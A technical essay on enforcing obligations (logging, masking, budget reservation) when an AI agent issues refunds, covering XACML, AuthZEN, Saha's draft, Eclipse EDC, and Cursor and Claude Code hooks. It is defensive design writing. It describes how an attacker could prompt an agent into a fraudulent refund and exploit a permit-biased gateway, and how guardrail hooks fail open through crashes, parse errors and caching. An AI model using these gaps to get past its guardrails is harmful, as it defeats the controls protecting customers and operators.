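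Obligations travel up this tree along with the results. If the final decision is D, the enforcement point receives

O(D) = { o : FulfillOn(o) = D, and every node from the one that holds o up to the root was evaluated and returned D }

The decision point returns an obligation only if it evaluated the policy containing it and that policy's result matches the decision at every level. It therefore drops an obligation from a policy that permitted the call if the overall decision is deny, which makes sense. The problem is that it also leaves out obligations from policies it never evaluated.

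Suppose two policies permit the 180-euro refund. The service team's policy permits refunds up to 200 euros and carries the obligations `reserve` and `mask`. The audit team's policy permits refunds by any registered agent and carries `log`. The shop combines them with permit-overrides. The decision point evaluates the service team's policy first, gets a permit and may stop there, because nothing in the other policy can change the result. The gateway then receives `reserve` and `mask`, carries out both and pays the customer. The refund has no log entry, and no component reports an error because each one worked correctly.

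With deny-overrides, the decision point has to keep checking for a deny even after it finds a permit, so it evaluates both policies and collects all three obligations. The XACML committee knew of this technique, but it works only for permits. *New Issue*, a 2011 message on the OASIS XACML mailing list, points out that ten permitting rules can return ten sets of obligations, while ten denying rules return just one, because evaluation stops at the first deny. The shop could therefore fail to log a refused refund.

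The set of obligations may also vary from one request to the next, because the standard lets the decision point process policies in any order under these algorithms. A message in *Minutes 7 March TC Meeting* (2013), on the OASIS XACML mailing list, noted that the standard itself describes the set as "not deterministic" for this reason. OASIS recommends an ordered algorithm where this is unacceptable. An ordered algorithm makes the result repeatable, but obligations can still be left out. If the service team's policy always comes first under ordered permit-overrides, the log entry will be missing every time.

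#### Separating obligations from decisions

Changing the combining algorithm just to collect obligations can also produce the wrong decision. In the 2013 thread, Mohammad Jafari gave the example of Alice and Bob, who went to couples counseling and later separated. Alice wants a new psychologist to read the notes. Either client's consent is enough, so permit-overrides is the right algorithm. But Bob consented on condition that the new psychologist doesn't see Bob's name and address. The decision should need only one permit, but the obligations attached to both clients' consent should apply.

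Chadwick disagreed, arguing that if one policy grants access without obligations and a single permit is enough, the other policies' obligations are irrelevant. That is a consistent reading of permit-overrides. Legg replied, in *Combining Obligations*, on the OASIS XACML mailing list, that a missing obligation is more likely to be somebody's mistake, and that an unnecessary obligation does less harm than a missing one. It is better, on this view, to encrypt something needlessly than to leave it unprotected when it needed encryption. Legg also observed that the people who write access policies are often not the people who care about the obligations. For example, project leaders set the permissions, but auditors care about the logs. I think Legg has the better argument for an agent that handles money, because a needless log entry does almost no harm.

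*XACML v3.0 Obligation and Advice Authority (OAA) Profile Version 1.0* (Legg, 2013) describes a design with two evaluations. The decision point first decides on access as usual. The system then adds the decision to the original request and evaluates a second set of policies, which exist only to select obligations. The second set is combined with deny-overrides, and because the rules in it only permit, the evaluation never stops early. The audit team can add one rule to this set, "log every refund", and it applies no matter which policy permitted the refund.

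The shop can get most of this benefit with less work by putting `log` on the outermost policy set, once for permit and once for deny. The decision point always evaluates that set, so stopping early further down cannot remove the obligation. This suits duties that apply to every call, but not those that apply to only some, such as masking. *Obligations in PTaCL* gives designers of new policy languages a more general method, which determines the obligations under any combining algorithm, including when part of an evaluation fails.

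### When obligations conflict

Obligations collected from several policies may conflict. For example, the service team's policy may show the last four digits of a card number while the payments team's policy hides every digit. XACML passes both obligations to the gateway and has no standard way to merge them. If each handler works on the original receipt and the gateway keeps only the last result, the agent sees four digits or none, depending on which handler ran last.

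It helps to treat each obligation as the set of outcomes that satisfy it. An outcome that satisfies both obligations must be in both sets. For the number of visible digits, and for the number of days the shop keeps a receipt, this gives

{0, 1, 2, 3, 4} ∩ {0} = {0}

[365, ∞) ∩ [0, 30] = ∅

In the first case, hiding every digit satisfies both policies. Software can apply this rule, called "strictest wins", without help. In the second case, one policy requires the shop to keep the receipt for at least a year and the other requires the shop to delete it within 30 days. Neither policy is stricter, and no outcome satisfies both.

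The first result depends on reading `keep_last: 4` as "at most four". If the service team needs exactly four digits so that the agent can tell customers which card will receive the money, the first set is {4}, the intersection is empty, and the two teams have to talk. The type definition should specify which reading applies.

| Two obligations on one refund | Combined result | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
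| Show at most four card digits; show none | Show none | Software |
| Log the agent and order; log the order and amount | Log all three | Software |
| Reserve 180 euros from the daily budget, required by two policies | One reservation of 180 euros | Software, if both refer to the same refund |
| Keep the receipt for 90 days; keep it for 365 | Keep it for 365 days | Software |
| Show exactly four digits; show none | None | A person |
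| Keep the receipt for 365 days; delete it after 30 | None | A person |

The duplicate reservation is easy to overlook. A gateway that carried out both `reserve` obligations would set aside 360 euros for a 180-euro refund and use up the daily budget too early, whereas two identical log entries do little harm.

A strictest-wins rule can also defeat the purpose of a control. In *Obligation Proposal*, a 2007 thread on the OASIS XACML mailing list, Rissanen described a hospital where ordinary access gets a normal log entry. A broad emergency permission lets staff open almost any record, but they must confirm the emergency, and their access goes into a special log that auditors read closely. The emergency permission also covers everyday access, so under strictest wins every routine access would need a confirmation and go into the special log, and the auditors could no longer find the suspicious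 cases. Rissanen therefore gave priority to the normal log entry wherever an ordinary permission applied.

Rissanen's proposal put each obligation in exactly one family, and each family had its own rule for combining obligations. The shop can do the same on a small scale by including a combining rule in the definition of each obligation type. It also needs a check across types, because `retain` and `delete` conflict only with each other, and a rule for either type alone would miss that conflict.

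The two policies in the receipt conflict may be about different data. The accountants need the order number, amount and date, while the privacy team wants the customer's address deleted. limecloud recommends separate retention periods for the data and for the audit record about them. The shop could then delete the address after 30 days and keep the rest for a year. Software shouldn't make this split on its own, since someone must confirm that the remaining record still meets the accountants' needs and the law. The shop should run the check when a team publishes a new policy, so that any conflict is found before it delays a customer's refund.

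### A safe order of execution

The gateway also needs an order for carrying out the obligations, and it cannot safely rely on their order in the list. In the refund decision, `log` comes before `mask` only because somebody wrote it first.

The payment is the only step the shop cannot reliably reverse, so anything that might stop it should come earlier. A contributor to an OASIS mailing list compared this to a cash machine, which debits the account before it dispenses the money and corrects the account if dispensing fails. Some customers may wait a while for the correction. `reserve` follows the same logic, since locking up an amount for too long is often better than overspending.

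After the payment, the receipt with the full card number exists in the gateway's memory. Masking must then come before any step that stores the receipt or sends it elsewhere. For the 180-euro refund, this gives the following order:

1. Merge the obligations, and refuse the refund if a conflict remains or a handler is missing.
2. Mask any card number in the request, for example in a free-text note, and write the first log entry.
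3. Reserve 180 euros.
4. Check that the permission has not expired, and pay.
5. Mask the card number in the receipt.
6. Write the second log entry from the masked receipt.
7. Store the request, the decision and the masked receipt for 365 days.
8. Return the masked receipt to the agent.

The first log entry comes before the reservation in case the gateway crashes between the two. Such a crash would leave only a harmless log entry, which staff can use to see where to look. If the reservation came first, a crash could leave 180 euros reserved with no explanation.

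Some combinations of obligations have no valid order. In Erik Rissanen's example, obligation A must happen before the action and obligation B after it, but a separate rule requires B before A. In the shop, this would happen if a policy required the payment to wait for a log entry that contains the receipt. A program can detect these cases by linking each step to the steps that must follow it and checking whether any path leads back to its start. Like the check for conflicts, this check should run when a policy is published.

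A gateway that simply follows the list in the decision does this after the payment:

```python
receipt = issue_refund(order, amount)
log.write(receipt)         # the full card number is now in the log
receipt = mask(receipt)
return receipt             # the agent sees only the last four digits
```

The agent never sees the full number, and both handlers correctly report success. But the full number is now in the log, where support staff, backup systems and perhaps an outside monitoring company can read it. If another agent reads the logs to investigate errors, a model receives the number.

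Repairing the log afterwards is hard because a trustworthy audit log does not allow changes to old entries. Saha's draft forbids updating or deleting entries in the decision point's record and recommends redacting sensitive fields when each entry is written. Swapping the second and third lines of the code above corrects the order.

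## What an enforcement point must do with an obligation it cannot carry out

A safe order of execution helps only if the gateway can carry out every step. Suppose the decision point allows the 180-euro refund, but the gateway cannot carry out the attached `log` obligation because the shop's log server is down. XACML's general rule is to deny access in such a case, but OASIS states that rule without qualification only in the background chapter of version 3.0. The binding chapter defines three types of enforcement point, and a permit-biased one would pay the refund.

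### What the gateway has to check

Under the usual rule for a permit with obligations, the enforcement point may grant access only if it meets three separate conditions: it understands the obligations, it can carry them out, and it will carry them out.

The gateway understands an obligation if it has a handler for that type and version and the handler accepts the parameters. Whether it can discharge the obligation depends on current conditions, since the `log` handler may work correctly while the log server is down. Whether it will discharge the obligation concerns future tasks, such as keeping a receipt for 365 days. The gateway cannot prove today that the receipt will still exist then, but it can check that the archive is working and has a retention rule for receipts.

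The gateway should make all these checks before it pays:

```python
def enforce(call, decision):
    if decision.value != "allow":
        attempt(decision.obligations)      # a failure here only raises an alert
        return refuse(call, "denied by policy")
    for ob in decision.obligations:
        handler = handlers.get((ob.type, ob.version))
        if handler is None or not handler.accepts(ob.params):
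            return refuse(call, "unsupported obligation: " + ob.type)
        if not handler.ready():
            return refuse(call, "temporarily unable: " + ob.type)
    return run_in_safe_order(call, decision.obligations)
```

The loop checks every obligation before the gateway carries out any of them. Otherwise the gateway might reserve 180 euros before finding that it has no handler for `retain`. An obligation can still fail after passing the `ready` check, for example if the log server goes down a moment later. The gateway's options then depend on whether the payment has already gone out.

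### Bias in XACML enforcement points

OASIS's base enforcement point follows a permit or a denial if it can discharge the obligations that come with it. A deny-biased one refuses everything except a permit whose obligations it can discharge. A permit-biased one allows everything except a denial whose obligations it can discharge. Read literally, the definitions give these results:

| Decision received | Base | Deny-biased | Permit-biased |
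|---|---|---|---|
| Permit, all obligations can be discharged | Access | Access | Access |
| Permit, one obligation cannot be discharged | No access | No access | Access |
| Deny, all obligations can be discharged | No access | No access | No access |
| Deny, one obligation cannot be discharged | Not settled | No access | Access |
| No applicable policy, or an error | Undefined | No access | Access |

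The case in the fourth row can be exploited. Suppose an attacker persuades the agent to request a refund on somebody else's order. The decision point denies the request and attaches a `log` obligation to the denial, but the log server is down. A permit-biased gateway may deny only if it can discharge the obligation, so it permits the refund and the attacker gets the money. Anyone who could overload the log server could cause this on purpose.

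In October 2004, Mary Kolencik asked on a developers' mailing list whether a denial becomes a permit when its obligation cannot be carried out. Someone signing as "seth" replied in *Base and Permit-biased PEPs*, advising Kolencik to forget the passage. Seth explained that an enforcement point that cannot carry out an obligation cannot make an informed decision, so in most systems it should deny. A follow-up message under the same title confirmed that a permit-biased enforcement point nevertheless permits the request.

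The base type has a gap in the same row. It may deny access only if it can discharge the obligations, but the definition does not specify what happens if it cannot. In 2012 Andrea Margheri, a student in Florence who was writing a formal semantics for XACML, asked what happens to permits and denials when obligations cannot be discharged. Hal Lockhart answered in *XACML 3.0 Obligations* that the enforcement point must not grant access on a permit, but he did not address denials.

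A gateway for an AI agent should be deny-biased. It should also try to carry out any obligation attached to a denial, and if that fails, alert somebody and keep the call refused, as in the code above. Permit bias makes sense where blocking people is more dangerous than letting them through, as with a fire door, but not for a refund. OASIS's security notes describe all enforcement points as having to deny without an explicit permit, which conflicts with the definition of a permit-biased one.

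OASIS allows a deny-biased enforcement point that has refused access to consult another decision point or submit a changed request. For example, if the masking handler for customer records breaks, the gateway could ask for permission to read only the name and address, which need no masking.

### Is denial always safe?

Members of the XACML committee's mailing list argued about the denial rule for years. One message defended the rule on the ground that all enforcement points would then behave the same way. In a 2002 reply, *7.7 Obligations*, Daniel questioned why the answer had to be denial. He argued that what an enforcement point did with a decision was outside XACML's scope, because it could respond to either a permit or a deny by locking people out of a building or by opening floodgates and drowning a town.

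Humenn, who had opposed the rule in 2002, returned to it in 2004 in *Obligations rear their ugly head*. Humenn described waiting while a parent was in the operating room and hoping that the hospital had not installed a conforming enforcement point. One of XACML's example rules let a physician act provided that the patient received an email. If the email system were down, a conforming enforcement point would withhold an X-ray or sonogram that the surgeons might need. Humenn added that an administrator could put such an obligation into a low-level policy without knowing which enforcement points would receive it.

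One participant replied in the thread that a power cut or network failure would also block access, and that an administrator could break the policy just as easily by choosing a bad combining algorithm. They also saw no point in writing interchangeable policies if each enforcement point could interpret the result as it liked.

Another message in *Obligations rear their ugly head* gives the better argument for the rule. Suppose a policy permits a data transfer with the obligation to encrypt the data using 3DES, and the enforcement point does not recognize that method. If it ignores the obligation, the data go out unencrypted and nobody knows. The writer therefore rejected Humenn's proposal to replace "must" with "should", which would have made every obligation optional.

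Humenn was right that denial can do harm, but the fault in the hospital example lies with a policy that made an email a condition of access to an X-ray. In 2004, the policy writer had no good alternative. According to Lockhart's history of the rule, version 2.0 introduced the duty to enforce obligations, along with the idea of bias, but provided no way to mark an action as optional. OASIS added advice in version 3.0 for this purpose. A hospital can now specify the email as advice instead of an obligation and still show the X-ray when the email server is down.

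#### Defining an obligation so that it rarely fails

Advice is the wrong choice for the shop's log, because the shop does not want unlogged refunds. Lockhart suggested another solution when Nick Duan raised the email problem again in 2012. Whoever defines the obligation decides what counts as discharging it. "Send an email" could mean any of the following:

- the recipient has returned a signed acknowledgment
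- the system has sent the email
- the system has put the email in a queue
- the system has saved a record of the task on replicated storage, and a permanent process will send the email once a connection is available

The choice has a measurable effect on availability. Say the refund depends on a log server, a budget database and an archive, and each works 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, all three are available together

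0.999³ ≈ 0.997

of the time. The gateway would have to refuse refunds for about 4.3 minutes a day on average, compared with 1.4 minutes for one system. If the definition of `log` accepts an entry on the gateway's own disk that a background job later forwards, an outage of the log server no longer stops refunds. The shop then risks losing entries if the disk fails before the job has run, so it may prefer to write each entry to two disks.

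#### An error is not the same as a denial

In 2004, the rule's defender conceded to Humenn that if the enforcement point does not support 3DES, the decision is still a permit and the failure is an error at the enforcement point. The defender was willing to call it an error because the user would be refused either way.

The difference between a denial and a failure to carry out an obligation matters more for an AI agent, because the agent chooses its next step partly from the message it receives. After "denied by policy" it may falsely tell the customer that no refund is due. After "temporarily unable: log" it can apologize and try again later. "Unsupported obligation" should go to the shop's engineers, since repeating the call will not help until they install a handler. The shop should also record the decision and the outcome separately, or staff will see an approved refund and not know why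 it wasn't paid.

Duan's more basic objection was that a decision point cannot make an enforcement point do anything, so the standard might as well drop obligations. Lockhart replied that an enforcement point likewise cannot ensure that the decision point uses the right policies. Saha also accepts in the AADP draft that no message can constrain an enforcement point whose code ignores it. The denial rule is still useful because a buyer can require it in a contract and test for it.

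### How AuthZEN reopened the question

The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN group again faced the problem of obligations that an enforcement point cannot carry out, because it had left obligations out of its core interface. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) names obligations as one possible use of the response's context but leaves the context's format and meaning to each implementation.

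Under that specification, a request must not go forward if the decision is false. A conforming gateway therefore cannot let a denied request through because it is unable to carry out an obligation, as a permit-biased XACML enforcement point can. If the decision is true and the gateway does not understand something in the context, it may reject the decision but does not have to. It could therefore pay the refund and ignore the `log` obligation, which is the outcome that the defenders of XACML's rule wanted to prevent.

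The OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Subgroup 1 (SG1) Charter* postponed work on advice and obligations until after the first implementer's draft, and raised the concern that obligations would shift some decision-making to the enforcement point. In *Thursday Meeting agenda + Pull requests*, Babeanu (2026) submitted a proposal in March to include obligations in a version 1.1.

The next day's discussion was mainly about whether AuthZEN also needed advice (Tulshibagwale, 2026, *Call notes*). Tulshibagwale thought it did, because decision points and enforcement points develop at different speeds and an older gateway may be unable to fulfill a new obligation. Roland Baum agreed that advice was useful and insisted that an obligation must never change the result, so a denial stays a denial. Only these two raised their hands in favor of including advice.

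#### Gazitt's proposal and Babeanu's answer

Omri Gazitt, who had missed the discussion, then proposed that both sides should declare what they support. Gazitt (2026), in *Obligations and Advices*, described the exchange as follows:

1. The enforcement point reads the decision point's published metadata and learns whether it uses obligations.
2. The enforcement point states in its request that it understands and honors obligations.
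3. The decision point returns its decision, with obligations if there are any.
4. The enforcement point carries them out.

Both sides would also need a registry of obligation types. Gazitt left open how the decision point should handle an enforcement point built for version 1.0, which does not support obligations and will not declare anything. The decision point could return false every time, leave the obligations out, or let its operator choose.

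Babeanu (2026), in *Obligations and Advices*, replied that there was "nothing to negotiate" because the enforcement point must refuse any obligation it does not understand or cannot follow, and the decision point does not need to account for which obligations those are. Babeanu did accept a separate profile (an add-on specification) and listing support for obligations in the decision point's metadata. Their disagreement was therefore narrow, over whether the enforcement point must also declare its abilities.

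Olivier's (2026) agenda for the next call, *Proposed agenda for March 26th, 2026*, still included the proposal. The OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Working Group* page now lists an "AuthZEN Profile for Obligations 1.0", so obligations have their own specification, as Gazitt had suggested. A gateway that supports Authorization API 1.0 may not support that profile, so buyers should ask specifically whether it does and how the gateway handles an obligation it does not recognize.

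### Ignoring unknown fields but not unknown obligations

Saha's protocol has a stricter rule than Authorization API 1.0. If an enforcement point receives an obligation of a type it does not recognize, it must not perform the action. It must also send the decision point a report that names the type, such as this one:

```json
{
  "protocol": "aadp/0.1",
  "permit_id": "int-90417",
  "outcome": "not_attempted",
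  "payload": {},
  "error": "unsupported obligation: x-shop.mask",
  "completed_at": "2026-09-01T10:15:04Z"
}
```

Reporting the failure improves on XACML, where, as Lockhart pointed out, the decision point receives no notice that the enforcement point could not comply. The shop's policy team can count these reports and within minutes find a gateway that has no masking handler. The outcome `not_attempted` also shows that no money has moved.

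Saha requires an enforcement point to refuse an action when it receives an obligation or verdict it does not recognize. It must ignore unknown optional fields, which a later minor version of the protocol may add. Otherwise, a new field with, say, a link to a help page would cause older software to stop every refund.

These two rules leave room for an error. Suppose the shop adds a field, `also_hide`, to its existing masking obligation to cover the customer's bank account number. An older gateway recognizes `x-shop.mask` and, taking the rule literally, ignores the new field. It masks the card number, reports success and passes the account number to the agent. A restriction that old software must not ignore therefore needs a new obligation type, or a version number that handlers check.

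#### A test for what software may ignore

*AuthZEN Profile for OAuth 2.0 Token Issuance* (Gazitt, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft from September, covers authorization servers, which issue access tokens to software. The authorization server is the enforcement point, and the decision point can return limits for the token. Gazitt calls the "may reject" rule of Authorization API 1.0 insufficient for token issuance. Under the draft, a server that does not understand an item must treat the permit as a denial if ignoring the item would produce a token broader than the decision point authorized.

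A limit on the token's lifetime meets the test, while the name of the user's department normally does not. In Gazitt's example of an item that only looks harmless, the decision point permits a payment and adds a claim (a statement inside the token) that limits transfers to 500 euros. A server that drops unfamiliar claims would issue a token without that limit. The decision point can therefore list such claims in `crit`, short for "critical", and a server that cannot apply a listed claim must refuse.

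The draft combines this refusal rule with discovery by requiring the decision point to publish that it supports the profile. By September, the person who had argued for negotiation had also written a strict duty to refuse.

Gazitt's test does not fit every obligation in the shop. The gateway must not ignore `mask`, because the agent would then see more than the policy allows. If the gateway ignores `log`, the refund is still 180 euros and the agent gains no additional access, so under the test the gateway could drop the log entry. That would be a mistake in a system that staff must be able to audit. For such duties, it is safer to follow XACML and let the policy's author mark each one as an obligation or as advice.

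#### When no obligations arrive at all

If the gateway cannot reach the decision point, it cannot determine which obligations would apply. Saha requires operators to choose explicitly how the gateway behaves in this case and recommends refusing every governed action. An operator may instead let the gateway use a stored list of low-risk permissions, but never for an action that would need a budget, an approval or an obligation. The shop's agent could then still look up opening hours during an outage, but it could not issue refunds, because every refund carries obligations.

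### Refusal and negotiation compared

A gateway that negotiates obligations must still be able to refuse, because it may declare that it supports `log` and then find the log server down. The practical choice is between refusal alone and refusal with a declaration in each request.

| | Refusal alone | Refusal and a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Depends on every gateway following the rule | The decision point can also deny requests from gateways that declare nothing |
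| Availability | A new obligation stops the affected calls at every gateway without a handler | The decision point can offer something the gateway can handle, such as a record without payment details |
| Old software | May ignore the obligation and run the call | Stands out because the declaration is missing |
| Effort | One check in each gateway | A shared format and type names as well, and declarations that stay up to date |

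The strongest reason for a declaration is that Babeanu's rule works only for gateways that implement it. An old gateway, such as one from 2025, cannot follow a rule its developers had never seen, so the decision point has to recognize such a gateway and answer false.

Authorization API 1.0 already has a place for this. Gazitt and colleagues mention the enforcement point's capabilities as an example of what the request's context may contain. The shop could use it as follows:

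```json
{
  "subject": {"type": "user", "id": "alice@example.com"},
  "action": {"name": "issue_refund"},
  "resource": {"type": "order", "id": "A-5531"},
  "context": {
    "amount": "180.00",
    "supported_obligations": ["log/1", "mask/1", "reserve/1"]
  }
}
```

The shop invented the name `supported_obligations`, so another vendor's decision point would not recognize it. Here `retain/1` is missing from the list, so the shop's policy returns false with a reason that names the missing type. The gateway must write the list itself, because if it copied the list from the tool call, the model could include types that have no handler.

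Leaving out the obligations is the dangerous one of Gazitt's three options for old gateways. A gateway could then avoid the log requirement by declaring nothing, and a configuration error would have the same effect. A requirement can be left out only if the policy would have allowed the call without it, which makes it advice rather than an obligation.

In 2002, Daniel rejected any protocol for communicating which obligations an enforcement point understands, calling it "an unworkable complexity". That objection is still fair for a company with one gateway, because its engineers can look up the installed handlers. Keeping track is harder for a company that uses gateways from several vendors. For that company, including a short list of supported obligations in each request is less trouble than finding out after an incident that one product had ignored obligations all along.

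### Installing handlers before changing the policy

Suppose the shop publishes a policy with the new `retain` obligation at 9 a.m. and installs the handler at 2 p.m. If its gateway follows the refusal rule, customers get no refunds during those five hours. If it ignores unknown obligations, refunds go out but nobody keeps the receipts. Installing the handler first avoids both problems, since a handler does nothing until a policy includes its obligation.

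A safe introduction takes five steps:

1. Define the obligation type, write its handler and install the handler on every gateway, including the standby that takes over when the main gateway fails.
2. Add the new type to each gateway's declaration, or to a list that the engineers maintain. Make the policy deny calls from gateways that are not on the list.
3. Publish the new duty as advice. Gateways with the handler carry it out, and the others may ignore it. Compare the number of refunds with the number of stored receipts.
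4. Change the advice into an obligation for a small share of calls, and look for refusals that name an unsupported type.
5. Extend the obligation to all calls.

The advice stage suits a new control. If `mask` replaces an older protection, the shop must keep that protection running until the obligation is in force, because a gateway that ignores the advice would otherwise pass on full card numbers.

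To retire an obligation, the shop reverses the order, removing the obligation from the policy before uninstalling the handler. To change versions, it installs the version 2 handler alongside version 1, switches the policies to version 2, and keeps the old handler until no policy requires it.

Rolling back a gateway can remove a handler that current policies need. Suppose a new release has an unrelated bug, and an engineer restores last month's version. That version has no `retain` handler, so the gateway refuses every refund. Before restoring the old release, the engineer should check which obligations the current policies use. If a handler is missing, the engineer should either add it to the old release or have the policy's owner approve a temporary change.

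## How custom obligations go unexecuted

If a gateway allows a call without carrying out its obligation, the shop's staff may not notice for months, whereas they would notice within minutes if it refused every refund. This omission happens most easily with custom obligations, such as the shop's `x-shop.mask`, which are types that one organization or vendor has defined and that other software does not recognize.

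Suppose the decision point attaches `x-shop.mask` to every `get_customer` call, so that the agent sees only the last four digits of a customer's card number. The protection can fail like this:

1. The agent calls `get_customer`, and the decision point allows the call with the obligation.
2. The decision point writes the decision, including the obligation, to its log.
3. The gateway runs the call, masks nothing and returns the record.
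4. The agent receives the full card number.

Six months later an auditor reads the log, finds a masking obligation on every read and wrongly concludes that no card number reached the agent. The entries accurately record that the decision point required masking, but it wrote them before the gateway acted, so they cannot show whether the masking took place. Saha wants policy authors to be able to assume that every obligation was "either honoured or visibly refused", but here the gateway skipped the masking without visibly refusing it.

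### A client library that returns only true or false

Developers usually call a decision point through a client library. A simple one might contain this function:

```python
def is_allowed(call):
    response = ask_decision_point(call)
    return response["decision"]      # the obligations are lost here

if is_allowed(call):
    return run(call)
```

For years this may have been all the gateway needed, but once the shop adds obligations to its policies, the function throws them away. The gateway never receives them, so the rule to refuse unknown obligations does not help. A safer library returns the whole decision. If it has to keep the old function for existing callers, that function can raise an error whenever the response contains an obligation.

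Policy engines can leave the same gap. Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a widely used engine whose policies, written in a language called Rego, can return any JSON value. The shop's policy could return this:

```json
{"allow": true, "mask": ["card_number"]}
```

`mask` has no built-in meaning in OPA, so a gateway that reads only `allow` will return the full record. When Microsoft introduced ACS, it similarly noted that OPA and Cedar, Amazon's policy language, decide reliably on structured inputs but do not define how the host should enforce the decision. A team that uses OPA alone has to write its own code to carry out obligations. In UPA, Raghav and colleagues give this task to a separate component.

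Some interfaces have no field for an obligation. *Hooks*, a page in the documentation for the AI code editor Cursor, describes scripts and prompts that run at set points, such as before a tool call. In a prompt hook, a language model judges a condition written in plain English and returns `ok` as true or false, with an optional reason. An obligation such as "mask the card number" could only go in the reason. A script that runs before a tool call can also return `ask`, which Cursor accepts but does not currently enforce. A developer whose script returned `ask` to have a 250-euro refund reviewed would get no error message and could not rely on the review happening.

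### A type name without a handler

Eclipse Dataspace Components (EDC) is open-source software that companies use to exchange data under machine-readable terms. A company that offers data through an EDC connector can require, for example, that the recipient be headquartered in the EU. The connector checks such constraints at fixed points called scopes, including when it generates its catalog, negotiates a contract and starts a transfer.

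For a constraint to take effect in a scope, a developer must bind its name to that scope and register a function that checks it there. If the binding is missing, the engine filters the rule out and ignores it in that scope, according to Eclipse EDC's *Policy Engine*. This is intentional, because it avoids repeated checks. For example, a connector that has verified a business partner's credential at the start of a transfer may not need to verify it again when it provisions the data. But the engine also ignores the rule if the developer forgot the binding.

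A spelling mistake can cause this. The EDC page shows a policy with a constraint named `headquarter_location`, but the explanation underneath refers to a function registered under `header_location`. In a running connector with that mismatch, the engine would not find the function.

Eclipse EDC's *Control Plane* describes two ways to catch such errors. Validation reports any constraint that lacks a scope or a function. An evaluation plan lists which constraints the engine will filter out in a given scope, and why, without running the policy. Companies need both, because a function bound only to the catalog scope can pass validation and still be missing during contract negotiation. Automatic validation of every new policy is off by default.

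EDC's constraints are conditions to check, and its policy functions return only true or false, even for what a policy calls a duty. They are therefore not tasks like masking. But the shop's gateway would have the same weakness if somebody wrote its loop this way:

```python
for ob in decision.obligations:
    handler = handlers.get(ob.type)
    if handler:                      # skips an unknown type without an error
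        handler.run(ob.params)
```

The `if` looks like careful programming, since it prevents a crash. In this case a crash before the tool call would have been better.

A registered check can also fail to apply any rules. The Eclipse Foundation bug report *Consumer pull transfer token validation does not apply any rules* describes this in EDC connectors from version 0.5.0 onward with a particular transfer setup. The code that should have validated access tokens applied none of its rules, so it did not check whether tokens had expired.

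Handlers may also exist only on a developer's own computer. When Cursor runs agents in the cloud, it loads hooks from the project's repository but not from the developer's home directory. Hooks that run before and after an MCP call are not available there. Cloud agents sometimes start in a read-only environment, and no hooks run during those first turns. This matters little for a hook that blocks changes to files, but a hook that controls what the agent may read would be missing when the agent starts reading.

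### A handler that fails while the action goes ahead

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also runs hooks. Each hook script returns an exit code, a number indicating how the script ended. According to Anthropic's documentation, 0 means success and 2 blocks the action. With any other code, the action normally goes ahead and the user sees an error notice. This is easy to get wrong because programs on Unix systems usually return 1 when they fail, and so does a Python script that crashes. If a policy script crashes before it can refuse a dangerous command, the command will therefore normally run.

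A mistyped path has the same effect, because the script never starts. If a hook that runs before a tool call exceeds its time limit, Claude Code discards the hook's output and continues with the normal permission checks. Since version 2.1.295, developers can set `onFailure` to `"block"`, which stops the tool call in all of these cases. Cursor has a similar setting, `failClosed`, which is off by default.

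These settings work best for checks before an action, but masking a result happens after it. A Claude Code hook can replace a tool's result, but if that hook fails, `onFailure: "block"` only has the same effect as exit code 2. Anthropic describes that exit code, after a tool call, as a way to show Claude a warning, since the tool has already run. The shop should not rely on this setting to keep a card number from the model. Masking in the server that hosts `get_customer` would be safer, because the server can return an error instead of the record. Cursor's equivalent hook can replace the output of MCP tools only, so a card number in a shell command's output would stay visible.

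A handler can even pass its test and still fail in use. In *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, a script denied a forbidden command when the user ran it by hand, but not when Cursor ran it on Windows. Cursor was adding a byte order mark, an invisible character, to the start of the data. The script could not parse the data, so its error handling fell back to "allow". Cursor received an ordinary "allow", with no sign that the hook had failed.

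Another forum thread, *beforeShellExecution hook*, is about a script meant to block `git push`. The script reached the right decision but built its reply by pasting the command into a JSON template. Characters such as quotation marks in the command could make the reply invalid, and Cursor allowed the command when it could not read the reply. Cursor confirmed the problem in the thread and said that allowing the command was the wrong default for security hooks.

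### A gateway that drops or caches part of the response

Some companies put another component between the decision point and the gateway, such as a proxy that translates between message formats. If the proxy supports only the fields `decision` and `reason`, it may drop the obligations. The gateway then receives a valid permission without them.

A simple defense is for the decision point to always send a list of obligations, even an empty one, and for the gateway to refuse any response without one. This catches a proxy that removes the whole field, but not one that removes a single entry. A digital signature over the complete response would catch both. Saha leaves proxies that can read the traffic outside the draft's guarantees and plans a signed permit for a later version. That permit would be tied to the exact action, an expiry time and the enforcement point entitled to use it. Its signature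 would also have to cover the obligations to reveal whether any had been removed.

Caches are harder to test. To save time, a gateway may cache, for ten minutes, the agent's permission to read customer cust-12345. On the first call, the gateway receives the full decision and masks the card number. If it cached only `true` and not the masking obligation, it returns the record unmasked on the second call, and a test that makes only one call will miss the failure.

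Storing the whole response is better, but not every obligation can be reused. The gateway can repeat `mask` as often as necessary. If it reused the decision for a 180-euro refund, including the reservation, it would pay out 360 euros with only 180 reserved. Saha's draft prevents this by making each permit valid for one attempt. A stored response may also be older than the current policy. If the shop publishes the masking rule at 9 a.m. and the gateway keeps responses for an hour, some reads could remain unmasked until 10 a.m. The gateway should empty its cache whenever the policy changes.

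Custom output can cause caching errors. Eclipse Foundation's *Bug* describes a policy service that could store evaluation results incorrectly because its developers had added a way to return plain JSON values from a policy.

### Data that moves on without its conditions

Even a gateway that carries out every obligation loses control of data once an agent copies them elsewhere. Suppose it releases a customer's address on condition that the shop deletes it after 30 days. The agent then delegates an apology letter to a second agent, called a sub-agent, and includes the address in the task description. The gateway has a deletion date only for the first copy, so the deletion job misses the one that is now ordinary text in the sub-agent's conversation.

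Cursor runs a hook before it starts a sub-agent. The hook's input includes the task description and the identifier of the parent conversation. The hook can allow or deny the sub-agent, but it has no field for passing on conditions. A company could still use the hook by keeping its own list of conversations that contain restricted data. The hook would look up the parent conversation in the list and deny any sub-agent that must not have those data.

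In Claude Code, a hook that a developer puts in a sub-agent's definition runs only while that sub-agent is running, so it does not protect data held by the agent that started the sub-agent.

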